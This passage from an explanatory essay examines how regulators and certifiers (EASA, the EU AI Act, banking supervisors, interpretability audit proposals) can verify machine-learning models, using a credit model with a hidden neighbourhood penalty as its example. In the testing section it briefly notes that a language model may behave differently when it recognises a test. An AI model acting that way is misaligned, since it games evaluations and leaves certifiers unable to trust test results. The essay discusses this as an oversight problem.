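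## Standards and supervisors' rules for certification

A certifier has to decide in advance whether a model will meet a requirement in every case its provider intends it for, whereas a court reviews a refusal that has already happened. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, has described in unusual detail what this involves for machine learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asked for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which the applicant wants approval. The paper suggests that authorities check whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones.

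Even a faithful explanation of one decision is too narrow for certification. Suppose a requirement states that where people live must not affect whether they get a loan, and the lender gives a certifier a perfect account of how every unit contributed to one applicant's score. If one applicant in fifty activates the neighbourhood detector, there is a 98 per cent chance that the account will show the detector inactive (h = 0). With accounts of 50 randomly chosen applicants, the chance of never seeing it active is still 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. The certifier would need about 150 accounts to bring this below 5 per cent, and would then still have to recognise that a phone prefix and some shop codes indicate a neighbourhood.

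### Pilots, engineers and accident investigators

EASA asks for different explanations for different people. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots, who need a simple account of an output when they use it. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to know more about the design. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, sets nine objectives for the latter.

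The applicant first lists the groups, other than end users, that need explanations and describes what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains in the trained model, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The applicant then chooses and documents methods that meet these needs. A method may explain a single output or the whole model.

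Explanations of single outputs cannot establish that a system has no unintended behaviours, just as 50 accounts of loan decisions might miss the detector. For explaining the model as a whole, EASA mentions methods for image-processing networks, such as displaying what a filter responds to or finding the inputs that activate it most. These methods examine the inside of the network without intervening in it, so they show what a part responds to but not how it affects the output. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

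Most of the other objectives require no account of the model's internals. The system has to indicate a confidence level for its output and monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within approved limits. It also has to be able to record data so that, after an accident, investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find out when communication between the system and its user got worse. These records resemble the logs that Bryson recommended for holding people to account.

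In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. It adds techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers systems that operate with no human present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to its opening chapters, the new text keeps the division between operational and development explainability. Its aim is to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. An applicant whose system makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be most catastrophic.

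None of these texts is binding yet. A separate EASA proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, quotes the agency as saying it plans a second proposal to connect these specifications to existing aviation rules.

IEEE 7001, the engineering association IEEE's standard for autonomous systems, grades transparency instead. It defines levels from 0 to 5 separately for several groups, including users, the general public, certification bodies and accident investigators. A system can therefore have a high level for users and a low one for certifiers, and a buyer can specify in a contract which level each group must get. But a level describes only how much a group can find out, so a lender could reach a high one with the detector still in place. The ISO/IEC specification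 of September 2025 also starts from each group's needs and gives guidance on methods that can meet them.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. Article 13 will require these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers will have to supply instructions describing the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations. Article 14 will require measures for human oversight, and Article 11 and Annex IV will require providers to prepare technical documentation on matters such as the system's design, logic and performance. These duties are separate from the individual's right to an explanation in Article 86.

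The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation for any of this. A lender could document the credit model by listing its four inputs, which might help a loan officer but would not show how the model combines two of them. Whether that list describes the system's "logic" depends on how much detail the assessor wants.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. An independent body assesses high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A lender that develops its own credit-scoring model would therefore certify it. The lender has complete access to the model's internals, which outside certifiers rarely get, but it also has an interest in finding no problems. Bordt and colleagues' warning about explanations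 from people with an interest in the outcome applies here, because the provider chooses both the methods and the cases.

Harmonised standards could limit this freedom. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a system that complies with one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A phrase such as "sufficiently transparent" needs the kind of detail a standard can provide before anyone can test a system against it. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared.

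The EU postponed the requirements partly because of this delay. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that late standards and missing guidance were central to the negotiations. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidance on how to apply some of the requirements.

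Two smaller changes in the same regulation affect what a certifier could find out. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which could leave less for anyone to examine. More providers and deployers may also now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would help a lender find out whether its neighbourhood penalty falls mainly on one ethnic group. FPF points out that the new text does not require them to check for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

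### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Without standards, providers have little guidance on which explanation methods to use. In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to rank these methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. All ten treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs, so the ranking includes no mechanistic methods.

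Sovrano and colleagues rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only the inputs that matter, whether it names all of them, and whether it captures the model's full rationale. Robustness covers whether explanations stay stable when the input barely changes and whether they resist manipulation. Complexity covers brevity and level of detail. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then checked them against the literature and changed every one.

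A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Within each group of properties, a method's score is

w = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ

and its overall score for a provision is the average of w over the groups that the provision requires. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which gives 0.8 overall.

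Before scoring, a filter removes methods that explain the wrong thing or do so at the wrong time. Article 11 documentation must describe the whole model before it is used, so the filter excludes LIME, anchors and two methods based on minimal changes to an input (DiCE and CEM), which explain only individual cases. For Article 86, which covers explanations of individual decisions, it excludes partial dependence plots because they show how the output changes on average as one input varies.

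| Provision | What the explanation must cover | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | One decision, afterwards | SHAP 0.80, anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Single outputs and the whole model, before and after use | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The whole model, before use | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

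RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to find short rules that imitate the model. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and condensing the results into simpler rules or trees for the documentation.

The filter is the most convincing part of the study, because it separates explaining a decision from describing a model. The ranking is weaker. SHAP comes first largely because it received the top rating of 5 on two faithfulness properties, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs that its values can be uninformative about a complex model. With a 3 on both, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just behind anchors. Third place is also less clear than it appears in the table, since the published ratings give RuleSHAP, DiCE and CEM the same overall score. The ranking held when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the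 ratings.

They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The credit model shows why this matters for certification. Its phone prefix lowers the credit score by 3 points for applicants with the shop codes and has no effect on the rest. If one applicant in ten has the codes, a partial dependence plot correctly shows an average drop of 0.3 points, which looks harmless beside the 2 points lost for a missed payment. The plot is the third-best method for documenting the whole model, yet it would conceal the penalty by averaging it.

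### When a bank cannot fully explain its model

Financial supervisors already approve models, and must decide how to treat those that nobody can fully explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviews the rules that several authorities apply to banks' models. Few of the rules mention explainability, but most imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic and have independent reviewers check that it is sound. The rules are also stricter for riskier models, and a model can be rated riskier because it is hard to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that explainability therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

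Authorities disagree about how well banks must understand the models they buy from others. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat a model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. US guidance lets them rely more on testing how the output responds to changes in the inputs and on comparisons with other models, and Japanese guidance accepts validation based on the best information available. In a 2024 British survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, because these came from third parties. A rule as strict as the Emirati one could therefore exclude many of the technologies firms already use.

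Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise, speaking for themselves and not for the Bank for International Settlements. A supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring of the model's outputs, more human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

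They suggest tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain types of loan, or set an output floor. With a floor of 80 per cent, for example, a bank whose standard calculation requires 100 million euros would have to hold at least 80 million, even if its own model produced a figure of 50 million.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, will apply a similarly flexible approach when its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers all models, including AI, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that it does not prohibit any type. During the consultation, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some throughout the final text.

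Under the guideline, each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which may depend on a model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and the potential effect on customers. When planning a black-box model, the institution should consider whether it needs alternative controls. Reviewers independent of the developers then assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. The institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if those responsible justify using it anyway.

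These arrangements are reasonable for protecting a bank from its own models, but they do much less for its customers. An output floor limits the damage if the lender underestimates its losses, but it does nothing for residents who need 30,000 more income than others. A circuit breaker would not stop the detector either, because the detector subtracts the same 3 points every day and never causes anything extreme enough to trigger it. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to reputation, and mentions unfair outputs in that context. A review could therefore pass the neighbourhood penalty as a minor risk to the lender, because customers are unlikely to notice it.

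International guidance for insurers goes a little further towards requiring explanations. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, supervisors could allow complex systems only alongside explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limits. Where the risks are high, insurers could use a simpler model instead. The guidance also distinguishes between audiences, since auditors and supervisors need more technical information than policyholders.

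### Certification through testing and monitoring

One could even argue from the safeguards in banking that a certifier can approve a model without any explanation of how it works. Regulators approve medicines largely on trial results, even when nobody knows exactly how a drug works. A model could similarly qualify through tests before use and monitoring afterwards.

The statistical argument for this is strong. Suppose a model fails in an unknown share p of cases, and a certifier tests n cases chosen at random from its intended use without seeing a failure. If p were large, this would be unlikely, since the probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

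p ≈ 3 / n

so 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails in less than about 0.1 per cent of such cases. The calculation is the same for a one-line formula and a network with billions of parameters.

Test results apply only while the model meets the same mix of cases in use as in the tests. One of EASA's objectives is therefore for the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the approved range and follow the approved distribution, so the operator knows when the results no longer apply. EASA gives priority to this kind of evidence. It regards learning assurance, its term for controls on data, training and testing, as a prerequisite for explainability, because explanations are impractical without confidence in the system's performance. But it acknowledges that these controls may leave the inner design of a neural network insufficiently transparent.

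Very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. To show that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a certifier would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Simulations can provide that many tests, but the certifier then has to judge how closely they match reality. Test results also don't establish the failure rate of a language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

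A more basic difficulty is that the certifier has to recognise a failure. If a camera system must detect a runway, people can easily check each image. If no more than 5 per cent of a lender's approved customers may default, the lender can test the model on past loans. But a certifier cannot tell from a single refusal whether it depended on where the person lives. A certifier who has addresses can compare neighbourhoods, and one who suspects the phone prefix can vary it. A certifier with neither the addresses nor that suspicion could review 3,000 decisions, including 60 about people who trigger the detector, and count all 60 as passes.

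Certifiers can use testing and monitoring to check whether a model meets performance requirements, without an explanation of how the model works. These methods are less suited to checking that a model does not rely on something prohibited, unless the certifier already knows how that reliance would show up in the outputs.

### Proposals for mechanistic evidence

Mechanistic evidence could in principle help with that second type of requirement, but none of these schemes requires it. EASA comes closest, since its applicants must provide evidence that there are no unintended behaviours and may use methods that look inside the model. However, they do not have to intervene on any internal part to show what it does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only as a glimpse into how a language model works, and they do not propose that supervisors ask for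 them.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that certifiers, auditors and insurers should use such evidence. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start. A model would have separate modules with few functions each, tamper-proof records that link its outputs to internal circuits, and parts that people can intervene on. A certifier could then run standard intervention tests and repeat them on each new version to check that the circuits still behave the same way.

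Building models for inspection could spare a certifier from searching an entire finished network for anything that works like h. If the lender built its model so that phone and shopping data could reach the score only through one module, the certifier could check that module alone, switching it off for any set of applicants to see every decision that depended on those data. This would solve only part of the problem, because income and payment records also carry some information about where people live, and the module might have legitimate uses that the certifier would have to separate from the penalty.

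Sengupta and colleagues also suggest, less persuasively, that auditors could verify that a model's circuits for detecting bias activate properly across demographic groups, as evidence that the model complies with anti-discrimination rules. But those circuits could work properly while another part of the model discriminates. The paper offers arguments but no tests of its own, and it acknowledges that designing for inspection may reduce a model's capability, that current tools don't scale to the largest models, and that there aren't enough experts or institutions to do the work. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's internals satisfies an audit but fails under scrutiny.

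A certifier needs a way to tell such a story from a sound finding. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has to create one before people can rely on its results where safety is at stake. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. A certifier who had seen only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

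Lan and colleagues list common mistakes and a check for each. They recommend testing an explanation on new and altered inputs, reporting the cases where it fails, running the same method on random networks, and confirming correlations by intervening. For activation patching, they also recommend repeating the test with different prompts, because the choice of prompt can change the result. Some of these checks would be easy to write into a standard, which could, for example, require the comparison with a random network for every claimed circuit.

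However, Lan and colleagues do not offer their list as a standard. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism of published work, and debate guidelines that remain open to revision. Another tool would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that people could see which claims to reconsider if one of these turned out to be wrong. They point to medicine, where researchers have developed a shared system for grading the certainty of evidence. They want people to test and refine the audit system in practice before anyone adopts or trusts it, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

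One condition they discuss shows how much work remains. Researchers often look for a circuit C in which every part is necessary. If F measures how far the circuit's behaviour differs from the whole model's, the condition is

F(C without k) > F(C) for every part k in C

This condition is a sensible way to exclude irrelevant parts from an explanation, but in the version of the credit model with a backup unit, it would also exclude either h or the backup. A circuit with both units fails the condition because removing either one alone doesn't change any score. For certification, a guideline would have to require an explanation to include every part that can produce the penalty, and finding all of those parts is harder than finding the smallest explanation.
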